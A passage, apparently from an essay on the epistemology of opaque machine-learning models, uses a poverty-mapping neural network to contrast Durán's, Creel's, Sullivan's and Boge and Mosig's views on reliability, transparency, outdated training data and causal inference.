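Sometimes the advice conflicts directly. If the network passes separate tests in every region and local officials find its results credible, but nobody can discover what it relies on, Durán's argument would support using it and Creel's would count against it. Suppose instead that the economist learns the network relies on roofs and roads, as she had hoped, but the survey used to train it is ten years old. The network would be more transparent, but Sullivan would still have reason to ask for a new survey, because metal roofs may have become cheap enough for poor families.

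The third use is to explain poverty. If the network relies heavily on roads, the ministry may wonder whether building more would make villages richer. None of these arguments would justify concluding this from the map alone, because governments may have built roads to the richer villages first. Under Boge and Mosig's approach, the ministry would treat the effect of roads as a hypothesis and test it on new evidence, for example by comparing changes in villages that get a road with changes over the same period in similar villages still waiting for one.
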